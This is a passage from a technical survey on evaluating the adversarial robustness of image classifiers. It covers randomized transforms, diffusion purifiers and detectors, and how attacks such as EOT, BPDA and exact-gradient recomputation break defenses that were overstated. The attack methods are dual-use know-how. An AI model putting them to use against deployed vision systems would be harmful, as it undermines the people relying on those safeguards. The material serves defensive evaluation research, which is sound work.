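Athalye and colleagues also applied the strict rule, which counts an attack as successful only if the defense misclassifies the image in all ten trials. Under this rule, resizing and padding still had 0.0% accuracy, and stochastic activation pruning had less than 10% at $\varepsilon = 0.031$, compared with 0% under the ordinary count. The strict rule keeps an attack from being counted as successful because of lucky random draws, but it overstates the accuracy a user would get from a single query.

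An attacker at the other extreme can resubmit the same picture until the defense makes a mistake. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the nag factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If the defense classifies a picture correctly with probability $p$ on each run, it does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. At $p = 0.99$, the chance of getting all 100 tries right is 37%. They compared randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the picture, with a version that reuses the same noise every time. The fixed version's accuracy stays the same however many tries the attacker gets, while the random version's accuracy falls below that level, even with 100 copies per vote.

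The bound $p^N \le q$, where $q$ is the fixed version's accuracy, holds only on average, although their paper presents it as a guarantee for each image. An unlucky fixed seed can make the model misclassify a particular image every time.

Lucas and colleagues recommend fixing the random seed in the defense itself, not only in the attack, so that the evaluator can differentiate and score a deterministic system. Under PGD, the fixed and random versions of randomized smoothing had about the same accuracy once each vote used around five copies, which suggests that the vote provides the robustness and the changing noise adds little. However, fixing the seed of a diffusion purifier lowered its measured accuracy from 88% to 67%.

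*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues for scoring the average output over all random draws, with enough samples to estimate it accurately before declaring an attack successful. This suits a system that averages its outputs. If the deployed system answers from one draw, the average describes a different defense, so the evaluator should score single runs and report the mean score. The evaluator should use the same rule to measure accuracy without an attack, because requiring a correct answer on every run lowers accuracy even on unaltered images.

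### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Later designers responded to EOT by adding more randomness. The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) picks several transformations from a large pool, gives each a random strength, and applies them in random order. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) reported accuracy up to 24 times that of earlier work, even against attacks meant to overcome obfuscated gradients. According to NVIDIA, the network's top five labels included the correct one for 57.1% of attacked images, and the tests used EOT with up to 40 draws.

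Some of the transformations have no useful derivative, so Raff and colleagues' attack used BPDA with small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) tested whether those networks worked. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt the defense and ran it on Imagenette, a ten-label subset of ImageNet. All their attacks used EOT and 40 steps at $\varepsilon = 16/255$. The table gives accuracy in percent.

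| Source of the gradient | 26 transformations | Only the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10 | 87.43 |
| Learned stand-ins for most, identity for a few | 52.32 | 65.28 |
| Identity for all | 36.49 | 41.25 |
| Exact where available, learned stand-ins elsewhere | 25.24 | not applicable |
| Exact for all | not applicable | 26.06 |

Attacks using the learned stand-ins were weaker than those using the identity, which needs no training. In the right-hand column nothing blocks the gradient, yet replacing exact derivatives with learned ones raised measured accuracy by 39 points. An evaluator who relied on the learned stand-ins would have concluded that dropping the five non-differentiable transformations made the defense stronger, although the best attacks left accuracy at about 25% and 26% in the two cases.

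Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several causes. Each stand-in had six small convolutional layers, so an output pixel could depend only on input pixels up to about 11 positions away, but cropping moves pixels much further in a picture 224 pixels wide. The designers' method also trained the stand-ins on untransformed pictures, although during an attack most stand-ins receive pictures that other transformations have already altered. The gradient also passes through several stand-ins in a row, so one inaccurate stand-in can spoil the result.

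### Reducing the noise in the gradient

Sitawarin and colleagues built a new defense from 33 differentiable transformations, including smooth versions of non-differentiable ones, to separate the effect of randomness from the effect of missing derivatives. They tuned the defense by automated search. Its accuracy on Imagenette was 70.79% under plain EOT and 6.34% under their own attack.

The attack changed plain EOT in three ways. First, it averaged the network's raw scores over the draws before computing the loss, whereas plain EOT averages the losses. The usual cross-entropy loss weights each draw by how far the correct label's probability is from 1. If that probability is 0.999 on one draw and 0.01 on another, the second draw counts about 1,000 times as much, although it already fools the network. A loss on the average raw scores gives both draws equal weight. Second, the attack gave more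 weight to gradients that travel through the network's shortcut connections, a technique from transfer attacks. Third, it used momentum, which carries over gradients from earlier steps and so reuses old draws with almost no extra computation.

Momentum alone lowered accuracy to 23%, while the other two changes together lowered it to 51%. With all three, accuracy leveled off only after more than 1,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, the new attack lowered accuracy to 29.91%, slightly below the 33.83% under plain EOT. That remaining accuracy may reflect real robustness, but ordinary adversarial training without randomness kept 45.30% on CIFAR-10 and 37.10% on Imagenette.

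AutoAttack did worse than plain EOT against the same defense, leaving accuracy at 85.46% on Imagenette even with 10 random draws per gradient. Its component attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, which may be due to a lucky draw. Counting every image misclassified at any point during the attack as an error lowered accuracy to 77.34%, still above the plain EOT result.

Borrowing techniques from transfer attacks makes sense because each random draw defines a slightly different network. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) classifies EOT as a transfer attack because it optimizes a perturbation against the average system, but the attack is evaluated on a single draw. In the paper's tests on diffusion models, perturbations built under different random settings had a mean correlation of 0.08. This explains why fitting one draw is a poor strategy, but a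 single perturbation may still work for nearly all draws, as EOT showed for random resizing and padding.

*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes another transformation-based defense, reports that BPDA with EOT reduced BaRT's accuracy to below 10% on two networks at $\varepsilon = 4/255$, a quarter of the limit in the Imagenette tests. It also reports that its own defense kept 60.19% accuracy on one network under a 40-step attack of this kind. That result still needs to be confirmed with an attack that reduces gradient noise, because the tuned defense also kept about 70% under plain EOT but later fell to 6%.

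### Defenses that need no averaging

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated several published EOT attacks with a single draw per step, otherwise changing only the number and size of the steps. The EOT attack on resizing and padding had used 1,000 steps of 30 draws, but 200 single-draw steps fooled the network on every image. The attack that the designers had called impossible therefore needs only 200 gradients per image, far fewer than the number of size and position combinations. Single draws also completely defeated stochastic activation pruning, over the same 500 steps as before. Averaging was unnecessary against this defense, whose apparent robustness had come from the one-step test and the numerical fault.

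*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reports a similar result for k-winners-take-all, a deterministic defense that Tramèr and colleagues had attacked by averaging over random perturbations. An attack with 40,000 steps and one perturbation per step succeeded on 98.4% of images. The paper's appendix notes that the earlier attack's code used the full 20,000 perturbations only from the 40th step on, so that attack computed closer to 1.2 million gradients than two million. The single-perturbation attack computed about a thirtieth as many.

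Averaging gradients over several random draws helped against stronger noise. For randomized smoothing on ImageNet with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, 100 steps with 10 draws each made the model output the attacker's chosen wrong label for 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each. Single draws worked better with small steps, while averaged gradients allowed larger ones. An evaluator who switches between the two methods without retuning the step size may misidentify why an attack is weak.

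### When noise only adds errors

A randomized defense has to stay accurate on ordinary images, so designers usually train the network on randomly transformed images. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection. If the network gives the same label whichever transformation is drawn, an attacker can ignore the randomness.

A simple example illustrates the argument. Each input is a single number drawn from one of two normal distributions, centered on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier labels the number by its sign, and the attacker may shift it by up to 1. The defense adds noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

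| Classifier | Correct before the attack | Share of those still correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% |

The last column makes the noise look useful because it leaves out inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Multiplying the two columns gives accuracy under attack over all inputs, which is 50% in every row. With a limit of 0.5 instead of 1, the same formulas give 69%, 61% and 64%, so the noise makes the classifier worse.

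Gao and colleagues' experiments on real images fit this account. On CIFAR-10 with a noise level of 0.25, training on noisy images raised accuracy without an attack from 14.7% to 77.9%, and the success rate of a targeted attack rose from 1.1% to 29.5%. The low success rate before training is little evidence of robustness, because a network with ten labels and 14.7% accuracy is close to guessing. However, the 29.5% success rate after training doesn't show that the remaining resistance is false. Gao and colleagues call these defenses "fundamentally flawed in their current form", but accept that randomized smoothing remains useful for proving robustness.

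By the same reasoning, an evaluator can remove the randomness from the surrogate when the labels on the candidates themselves vary little from draw to draw. The less they vary, the better the candidates should carry over to the full defense. Removal should work perfectly against the defense in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which multiplies the network's scores by a random factor to confuse attackers who can only send queries. In the paper's tests, averaging 10 draws increased the number of queries in a Square attack from 1,000 to 10,000, and a wider range of factors made the attack less successful. A white-box attacker can avoid the extra queries by deleting the scaling, because a positive factor, like a softmax temperature, leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

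## Handling components that purify or optimize the input

Random resizing takes one operation, but some components run a loop on each picture before the network classifies it. A purifier of this kind may alter the picture a hundred times, each time making it a little more like ordinary pictures. Other components run a similar loop on the network's internal values. Researchers use the term "adaptive test-time defenses" for defenses that optimize something for every input. Here "adaptive" describes the defense, not the attack. An evaluator can keep, replace or shorten the loop, and for some purifiers this choice has changed measured accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

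### What a loop does to the gradient

A long loop can make the gradient vanish, as any very deep network can. If each of 100 steps shrinks the gradient by a tenth, only about 0.00003 of it reaches the pixels. PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ limit can still work, because it uses only the gradient's signs, provided that rounding errors haven't changed them. The problem is more serious when the loop settles at the nearest of several resting points. Small changes to the input don't affect where it settles, so the derivative is close to zero even when computed perfectly. A larger change could still move the input to a different resting point and a different label.

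Memory is the other obstacle. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 steps of a diffusion purifier into 40 GB. At that rate, 100 steps would need about 200 GB. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists unusable gradients, high memory use and randomness as the reasons general attack frameworks had failed against such purifiers.

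### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend uses a generative model to rebuild the input as a more probable image nearby. It claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.031$ with an ordinary classifier, and dismissed attacks through the whole purification loop, arguing that the gradients would vanish and the attacks would require too much computation.

Athalye and colleagues avoided both problems by using BPDA with the identity, which reduced accuracy to 9%. The identity suits PixelDefend because the purified picture has to stay close to the input. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust. Their copy of the defense used PixelCNN++, a newer generative model, because a trained version was available.

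Defense-GAN uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of random numbers $z$ into a picture resembling its training data. To classify an input $x$, the defense uses gradient descent from several random starting points to find the $z$ whose picture $G(z)$ is closest to $x$, and then classifies $G(z)$. The designers' own attack differentiated through this search. Even with no limit on the size of the change, it fooled the most vulnerable model on only 30% of pictures and the strongest on under 5%. An attack without such a limit should always succeed, so the low success rates suggested that the gradient was broken.

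Athalye and colleagues removed the search from the attack with a technique called reparameterization. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the purifier $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. For such pictures,

$$f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)),$$

and the attacker can adjust $z$ without differentiating through $g$ at all. If Defense-GAN always found the closest picture, the generator itself would serve as $h$, because the closest generated picture to $G(z)$ is $G(z)$. The attack therefore minimizes

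$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where the first term keeps the picture close to the original, $\ell$ is small when the classifier gives a wrong label, and $c$ balances the two. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it doesn't vanish.

This attack succeeded on every MNIST picture. It needed an average $\ell_2$ change of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. However, these results are for a perfect search. When given $G(z)$, the real search stops before it reaches the closest picture and returns a slightly different one, which made the adversarial examples fail.

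Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real defense using BPDA with the identity, as they had with PixelDefend. Accuracy was still 55% with changes of up to about 4.0 in $\ell_2$ distance, nearly twice the average that had defeated the perfect search. They attribute the failure of the reparameterized attack to the imperfect search but don't explain why BPDA stopped at 55%. The identity is probably a poor approximation here, because Defense-GAN can return only pictures that its generator can produce and so may discard a pixel change or turn it into a different one. The defense fails completely when its search is perfect, and the remaining 55% depends on errors in the search. A better attack on those errors might lower it further.

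### How diffusion purification works

Most recent purifiers use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from pictures. DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues proposed in 2022, is the standard example. It first adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to the input:

$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;\epsilon.$$

The noise level $t^*$ determines $\bar\alpha$, the fraction of the original signal's variance that remains. On CIFAR-10 the designers chose $t^* = 100$ out of 1,000 levels. With the usual noise schedule, this multiplies the picture by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. An attack limited to 8/255 can change a value by at most 0.063 on that scale, about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

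DiffPure then removes the noise in 100 small steps. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the noise in the current picture, and the purifier subtracts part of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise. The base network classifies the final picture. The designers expected the noise to mask the attacker's changes and the denoising steps to rebuild an ordinary picture. A low noise level may leave the attacker's changes in place, while a high one erases the subject of the picture. In Lee and Kim's tests, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell steadily as the noise increased, while accuracy under attack rose until about level 200 and then fell.

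### Four treatments of the backward pass

Identity substitution requires the least computation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares the effects of different purifiers on unaltered images. Blurring and JPEG compression left the structure of an image largely intact, while diffusion purifiers changed it substantially. The paper concludes that the identity function approximates filters and compression reasonably well, but not diffusion purifiers.

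The adjoint method treats denoising as a continuous process and computes the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction. It rebuilds the intermediate images instead of storing them. The method is exact in theory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. DiffPure's designers used it with AutoAttack and reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*.

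Recomputation, also called checkpointing, gives the exact gradient but takes more time. The attack stores only the image after each step. On the backward pass, it takes the last stored image, reruns that one step, differentiates through it, frees the memory and moves to the previous step. For a CIFAR-10 image, the 100 stored copies take up only about 1.2 MB.

Lee and Kim proposed using a shortened diffusion purifier as a surrogate for the full one. It removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so it fits in memory and the attack can differentiate through it directly. The evaluator then scores the candidates on the full purifier. Unlike the identity function, the shortened purifier still uses the real diffusion model, so its derivative reflects much of what the full purifier does.

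The table gives DiffPure's accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

| Backward pass | Attack | Accuracy | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | BPDA with EOT | 81.45 | Lee and Kim |
| Adjoint method | PGD with EOT | 74.38 | Lee and Kim |
| Adjoint method | AutoAttack | 70.64 | DiffPure's designers |
| Coarser surrogate | AutoAttack | 63.60 | Lee and Kim |
| Coarser surrogate | PGD with EOT | 46.84 | Lee and Kim |
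| Exact, with recomputation | PGD with EOT | 45.83 | *ADBM* |

The last figure comes from *ADBM* (2024), which combined recomputation with many random draws and many attack steps. It is within about a point of the surrogate's result, which suggests that shortening the loop weakens the attack only slightly. It doesn't prove that the surrogate is as good as the exact gradient, because the two evaluations differed in other settings.

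The gradient method also affected which attack looked stronger. AutoAttack left lower accuracy than PGD with the adjoint method, although the two figures come from different evaluations. PGD was stronger by almost 17 points when the surrogate was used, so an evaluator who had compared the attacks using adjoint gradients might have dropped the better one.

Lee and Kim found similar gaps for other defenses. GDMP, a variant of DiffPure that purifies the picture several times, had 75.59% accuracy under BPDA and 24.06% under the surrogate. DISCO, which predicts clean pixel values with a trained network, had 47.18% accuracy under BPDA and 0% when the attack used the defense's own gradient.

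GDMP also shows how BPDA can hide a design mistake. GDMP uses guidance, which pulls each intermediate picture back toward the original input to preserve the picture's subject. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without guidance and with guidance based on each of two similarity measures, mean squared error and SSIM, which compares local structure.

| Guidance | No attack | BPDA | PGD with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
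| None | 87.70 | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| Mean squared error | 89.96 | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| SSIM | 93.75 | 74.02 | 6.88 |

Under BPDA the three versions look about equally robust, so a designer would choose the SSIM version for its higher accuracy on unaltered pictures. Under the surrogate attack, however, that version is by far the weakest. Guidance pulls the picture toward the input, which during an attack already contains the attacker's changes, so stronger guidance probably preserves those changes too.

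Lee and Kim recommend PGD with averaged gradients, differentiating through the whole defense if memory allows and using the surrogate otherwise. Their attack ran 200 steps with 20 draws each, or 4,000 purifications per picture, which took so much computation that they tested only 512 pictures. At that sample size, the standard error of a 50% accuracy figure is about 2.2 percentage points. Their reported margins of about one point don't include this error, because they come from repeated runs on the same pictures.

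### When purified copies disagree

Lee and Kim's attack averages gradients over random purifications, which works well if one change to the picture can fool most of the purified copies. But suppose half of the copies get the wrong label when a certain pixel becomes brighter, and the other half when it becomes darker. Their gradients cancel in the average, so the attack doesn't change that pixel, although either change would fool half of the copies. Wang, Fu and colleagues called this a gradient dilemma in *DiffHammer* (2024) and proved that when two groups of purifications need sufficiently different changes, an attack on the average does worse than an attack on one group alone.

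The DiffHammer attack purifies the picture ten times at each step. It estimates on which of the ten purified copies a single shared change could fool the classifier, and gives more weight to the gradients of those copies. To save time, it uses gradient grafting, which combines the ten gradients at the classifier's input and sends the result back through only one of the ten purifications. Differentiating through all ten would have lowered DiffPure's accuracy by another 3.5 points but taken about ten times as long. Replacing the purifier's derivative with the identity raised accuracy by 27.4 points.

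The table shows results on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, using a larger classifier than the main comparison above. "Average" is the mean accuracy over ten purifications of each picture, and "all ten" is the share of pictures that the defense classified correctly every time. The other purifier in the table, likelihood maximization, adjusts the input until a diffusion model can denoise it with little error.

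| Attack | DiffPure, average | DiffPure, all ten | Likelihood maximization, average | Likelihood maximization, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98 | 76.56 | 87.77 | 74.61 |
| BPDA with the identity | 70.74 | 36.72 | 55.27 | 27.54 |
| PGD with EOT | 52.73 | 31.05 | 17.99 | 9.38 |
| DiffHammer | 42.54 | 22.66 | 16.15 | 8.01 |

The "all ten" columns represent an attacker who can resubmit the same picture ten times, the threat that Lucas and colleagues had described. DiffPure's "all ten" accuracy of 22.66% under attack should be compared with its "all ten" accuracy of 76.56% without an attack, rather than with the 90.98% it achieves on a single try without an attack. Even with no attacker, nearly a quarter of the pictures got a wrong label at least once in ten tries.

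DiffHammer's advantage over PGD comes partly from blending each gradient with those from earlier steps, in addition to choosing among purified copies. This blending is similar to the momentum that helped Sitawarin and colleagues against random transformations. When Wang and colleagues made DiffHammer rely less on earlier gradients, DiffPure's accuracy rose by about 2 points. Most of the 10-point gap therefore probably has another cause, but their comparison doesn't isolate it.

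*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested diffusion purifiers against an attacker who knows the random draws, and found that the purifiers could not remove adversarial changes. It attributes their robustness to randomness that keeps the attack from finding an effective direction. The white-box setting doesn't reveal these draws to the attacker, so the test explains where the robustness comes from but doesn't lower a defense's accuracy in that setting.

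### Errors in the exact gradient

Recomputation gives the exact gradient only if the attack repeats each step exactly. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) reported in *DiffBreak* that every implementation of recomputation they found in earlier attack code had errors. A widely used software library rounded the time values that specify the noise level for the diffusion model, so some code may have called the model with slightly different values on the backward pass. Other code drew new random noise when it repeated a step. The new noise matters little for plain DiffPure, because noise that is only added to a picture doesn't affect the derivative. For a guided purifier, whose later calculations depend on the noise, it can turn the gradient in the wrong direction.

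Guidance caused a larger error. In a guided purifier, the attacker's picture affects the result both through the chain of denoising steps and through the guidance at each step. If $x_t$ is the picture at noise level $t$, and each step computes $x_{t-1} = s_t(x_t, x)$, then

$$\frac{d x_{t-1}}{dx} = \frac{\partial s_t}{\partial x_t}\,\frac{d x_t}{dx} + \frac{\partial s_t}{\partial x}.$$

Basic recomputation leaves out the last term. Some recent purifiers start from pure noise and use the input only as guidance, so $dx_t/dx$ is zero at the start and the last term is the only source of gradient. Without it, the computed gradient is zero at every step, so PGD can't update the input. Kassis and colleagues say that no earlier implementation had included the guidance gradients.

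They also used more random draws, up to 128 per step on CIFAR-10. Many earlier attacks purified the copies one at a time, which made large numbers of draws impractical. They report that standard AutoAttack with the corrected gradient clearly outperformed earlier attacks, even when the evaluator scored each picture on a single purification. When the attacker could try several purifications, accuracy fell below 17.19%, lower than expected from DiffHammer's results.

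Kassis and colleagues disagree with Wang and colleagues about why earlier attacks were weak. Wang and colleagues argue that purified copies of the same picture need different changes, in which case more draws only give a more precise estimate of an unhelpful average. Kassis and colleagues mainly blame noisy or wrongly computed gradients, which more draws and better code should fix. They report that attacks designed for diffusion purifiers, including DiffHammer, did worse than ordinary gradient attacks once the gradients were correct. This result favors their explanation, although some pictures may still have the conflict that Wang and colleagues describe.

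Kassis and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that, because the diffusion model is itself a neural network, a gradient passed through it can find inputs that make it produce pictures the classifier gets wrong. Designers had assumed that the model always returns an ordinary picture, so an attacker could only try to get a perturbation past it. Kassis and colleagues present their argument as a proof that such attacks defeat the principle behind purification. The theorem describes what the attack optimizes, but it doesn't guarantee success within a given perturbation limit, which only experiments can show.

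In experiments by Kassis and colleagues, a majority vote over several purified copies restored part of the robustness. To defeat the vote as well, they made smooth changes spread across neighboring pixels, which the added noise is less likely to drown out, and accuracy fell to about 0%. *TARO* (2026), which tested the same attack, reports that the attack keeps the altered picture similar to the original under a perceptual measure but not under a standard distance limit, so the 0% isn't an upper bound on accuracy at $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

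### Comparing the defense with its base network

A purifier that runs a network a hundred times should at least make the classifier more robust. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested whether defenses of this kind do. They sorted recent adaptive test-time defenses for image classifiers into categories, attacked a representative set in separate case studies, and compared the results with static defenses, whose computation is the same for every input.

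None of the defenses significantly improved on static ones. Some were less robust than their base network, although they took more computation to classify each image. Croce and colleagues still consider the approach promising and extend the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues with steps for testing it.

Comparing accuracy with and without the component is most useful when the base network already has some robustness from adversarial training. An ordinary classifier has close to none, so any accuracy left after an attack looks like a gain. With a more robust base network, the component can lower accuracy, and an incomplete attack can make that loss look like a gain. For example, SODEF passes the network's internal values through a differential equation designed to settle at a stable point. Lee and Kim tested it on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, under which the base network alone had 53.69%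 accuracy. With SODEF added, accuracy was 57.76% when the attack computed gradients with the adjoint method and 49.28% when it differentiated through the computation directly. SODEF therefore lowered accuracy by more than 4 points, although the adjoint attack made it appear to raise accuracy by about 4.

The DiffPure paper had reported, also using the adjoint method, that purification made adversarially trained classifiers more robust. Using the better gradient, Lee and Kim found that it made them less robust. One such classifier had 69.03% accuracy alone, 58.24% with purification at noise level 100, and 52.97% at level 200. Another fell from 55.32% alone to 54.02% and 51.52% at the same two levels. These classifiers had been trained to resist changes to ordinary images, not purified ones, which may explain the loss.

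Comparison with the base network can also reveal that an attack using the exact gradient is weak. Wang and colleagues combined likelihood maximization with an adversarially trained classifier that had 60.0% accuracy on its own. PGD, differentiating through the purifier, left 69.4% accuracy, so the purifier seemed to help, but BPDA with the identity left 56.9% and DiffHammer left 56.5%. For the ordinary classifier in the table above, PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 18.0% accuracy against 55.3% under BPDA. An evaluator who had tried only PGD or only BPDA would have overstated accuracy by at least 12 points for one of the two classifiers.

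### How recent papers test purifiers

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, followed Lee and Kim's recommendations closely. Their method, SSNI, gives each picture its own noise level. A trained network first estimates how strongly and in which direction a picture should move to become more typical of ordinary pictures. The size of that estimate, called the score norm, tends to be larger for attacked pictures, so SSNI adds less noise when it is small to avoid damaging pictures that don't need purifying.

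Their main attack ran PGD with the shortened surrogate on 512 CIFAR-10 images, using 200 steps and 20 draws per step. They also reported results for BPDA with the identity, AutoAttack and two attacks designed for or with diffusion models. The table gives accuracy in percent at $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

| Attack | DiffPure | DiffPure with SSNI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.71 | 93.29 |
| BPDA with EOT | 81.90 | 82.10 |
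| AutoAttack | 66.73 | 66.94 |
| Diff-PGD | 54.95 | 56.10 |
| PGD with EOT | 47.98 | 48.63 |
| DiffAttack | 47.16 | 48.15 |

SSNI clearly raises accuracy on unaltered pictures, and the results support the claim that it does so with little loss of robustness. They do not show that it makes DiffPure more robust, because the gain of 0.65 points under PGD is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. A simpler version of SSNI, which adjusts the noise in proportion to the score norm, lowered accuracy under the same attack to 46.35%.

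The attack may also not have targeted SSNI's new component. The attack recalculates the noise level at every step, so each candidate image gets the right amount of noise. But its loss measures only the classifier's mistakes, and SSNI converts the score norm into a whole number of denoising steps, a conversion with no useful derivative. An attacker could add a loss term that rewards a low score norm, so that SSNI treats the attacked image as clean and adds little noise. The attacks Sun and colleagues describe do not include such a term.

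They used the surrogate because they considered the exact gradient of DiffPure's 100 steps impossible to compute. *ADBM* had already computed it with recomputation a year earlier, so it was possible but slow. The two treatments agree closely for DiffPure, so a large error from this source is unlikely, but they may not agree as closely for SSNI, because its loop length varies from picture to picture.

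Lee and Kim designed a purifier based on their own recommendations, and Sun and colleagues retested it too. It purifies each picture eight times, adding more noise in the later rounds. Lee and Kim had reported 55.82% accuracy, and Sun and colleagues measured 56.05% under PGD and 56.04% under DiffAttack. Retesting therefore supported their figure, unlike DiffPure's original 70.64%. However, both teams used surrogate gradients, so a weakness in that method would have affected both results.

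Evaluation practice still varies. *PurSAMERE*, published in 2026, optimizes each picture in a loop and bases its white-box figures on BPDA with the identity, the same method that had overstated DiffPure's accuracy by about 35 points. *TARO*, from the same year, used the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*. That attack reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0%, while *TARO* reports substantially higher accuracy for its own defense. It also reports that its defense resisted examples built against one of the other purifiers, but this transfer test adds little because the attack ignored the new defense. The direct result is better evidence, though the designers ran the test themselves, using an attack that Kassis and colleagues had developed for earlier purifiers.

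## Handling detectors and defenses with several parts

A purifier tries to repair a suspicious picture, whereas a detector lets the system refuse to label it. Most detectors compute a score for each picture, and the system rejects the picture if the score crosses a threshold. An attack succeeds only if the classifier gets the picture wrong and the detector accepts it.

### Scoring a defense that can reject

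A system that rejected everything would stop every attack, so the evaluator has to fix the threshold on unaltered pictures before measuring robustness. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, set it so that the system rejects at most 1% of the unaltered pictures it would otherwise label correctly. Their detector is the network's own confidence $c(x)$, the probability it gives to its top label, and the system accepts a picture if $c(x) \ge \tau$. They define the robust test error as

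$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,\; c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau}\;\mathbb{1}[f(x_n+\delta)\neq y_n]}{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{1}[c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau]}.$$

The numerator counts the test images that some permitted change can make the system accept and misclassify. The denominator counts the test images for which the system accepts at least one permitted version. If the system accepts some version of 980 out of 1,000 images, and misclassifies an accepted version of 392 of those, the error is 392/980, or 40%. At $\tau = 0$ the system accepts everything, so the error equals one minus ordinary robust accuracy.

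The unaltered picture is a permitted version, so a threshold that rejects few ordinary pictures keeps the denominator close to the full test set. A much stricter threshold could shrink both counts, and a low error would then describe only the pictures that the system still labeled. The formula also counts rejecting an attacked picture as a success for the defender. If an attacker benefits from making the system reject genuine inputs, the evaluator has to count rejections separately.

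Many papers on detectors report the area under the ROC curve, which summarizes performance over all thresholds. Stutz and colleagues avoid it because it includes thresholds that reject more ordinary pictures than any user would accept.

The defense by Stutz and colleagues trains the network to become less confident as an image moves away from the original. Standard PGD is a poor test of this defense because it lowers the probability of the correct label without ensuring high confidence in a wrong one. With ten labels, it may end at a wrong label with a probability of 20%, which the system rejects. Stutz and colleagues instead raised the highest probability of any wrong label, so a single loss served both to cause an error and to avoid rejection.

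This attack still needed many attempts. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the best single run at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ gave an error of 23.6%. The error rose to 39.1% when Stutz and colleagues took the most confident adversarial example for each image from 7 attacks with 84 restarts. For an ordinary adversarially trained network that could also reject images, the two figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. An evaluator who relied on the best single run would have ranked the two networks correctly but measured a gap of 28.5 percentage points instead of 16.9.

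### Ignoring the detector

The cheapest treatment is to attack the classifier alone and run the detector afterwards. It assumes that a picture made to fool the classifier will look ordinary to the detector. Designers often train their detectors on the output of exactly such attacks, so the assumption usually fails and the defense looks strong. But it held for a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which depends on how the distances from a picture to its nearest neighbors are spread out:

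$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\left(r_k(x)/r_i(x)\right)}.$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest picture in a batch of unaltered ones, measured on the values inside one layer of the network. Three neighbors at distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 give a LID of about 3.3, while distances of 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give about 19. The detector's designers found that adversarial examples from existing attacks had higher LIDs, and trained a simple classifier to recognize them from the LID at every layer. They did not intend it as a defense, but they tried to evade it by adding a LID term to an attack's loss. The attack never succeeded, even with no fixed limit on how much it could change the picture.

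Athalye and colleagues traced this failure to the gradient, which shows how to change the distances to the picture's current neighbors, whereas the picture needs different neighbors to get a low LID. They then ignored the detector and generated pictures that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence. At $\varepsilon = 0.015$, accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the attacked pictures as ordinary, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. The paper's summary of results lists 5% accuracy at the larger limit of 0.031 and doesn't explain the difference. They tested two versions of the detector, one trained on the fast gradient sign method and the other on an attack that searches for the smallest successful change. Both had probably learned to recognize the products of particular attacks.

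Stutz and colleagues later attacked a LID detector on CIFAR-10 in the same way, using losses with no term for the detector. At $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the robust test error was 99.0%, compared with 100% for an undefended network.

### Adding the detector to the loss

An evaluator who wants the attack to take account of the detector usually adds a term for it. Let $g(x')$ be the detector's score, positive when it rejects the picture, and let $\mathcal{L}(f, x', t)$ be small when the classifier returns the attacker's target label $t$. The attack then minimizes

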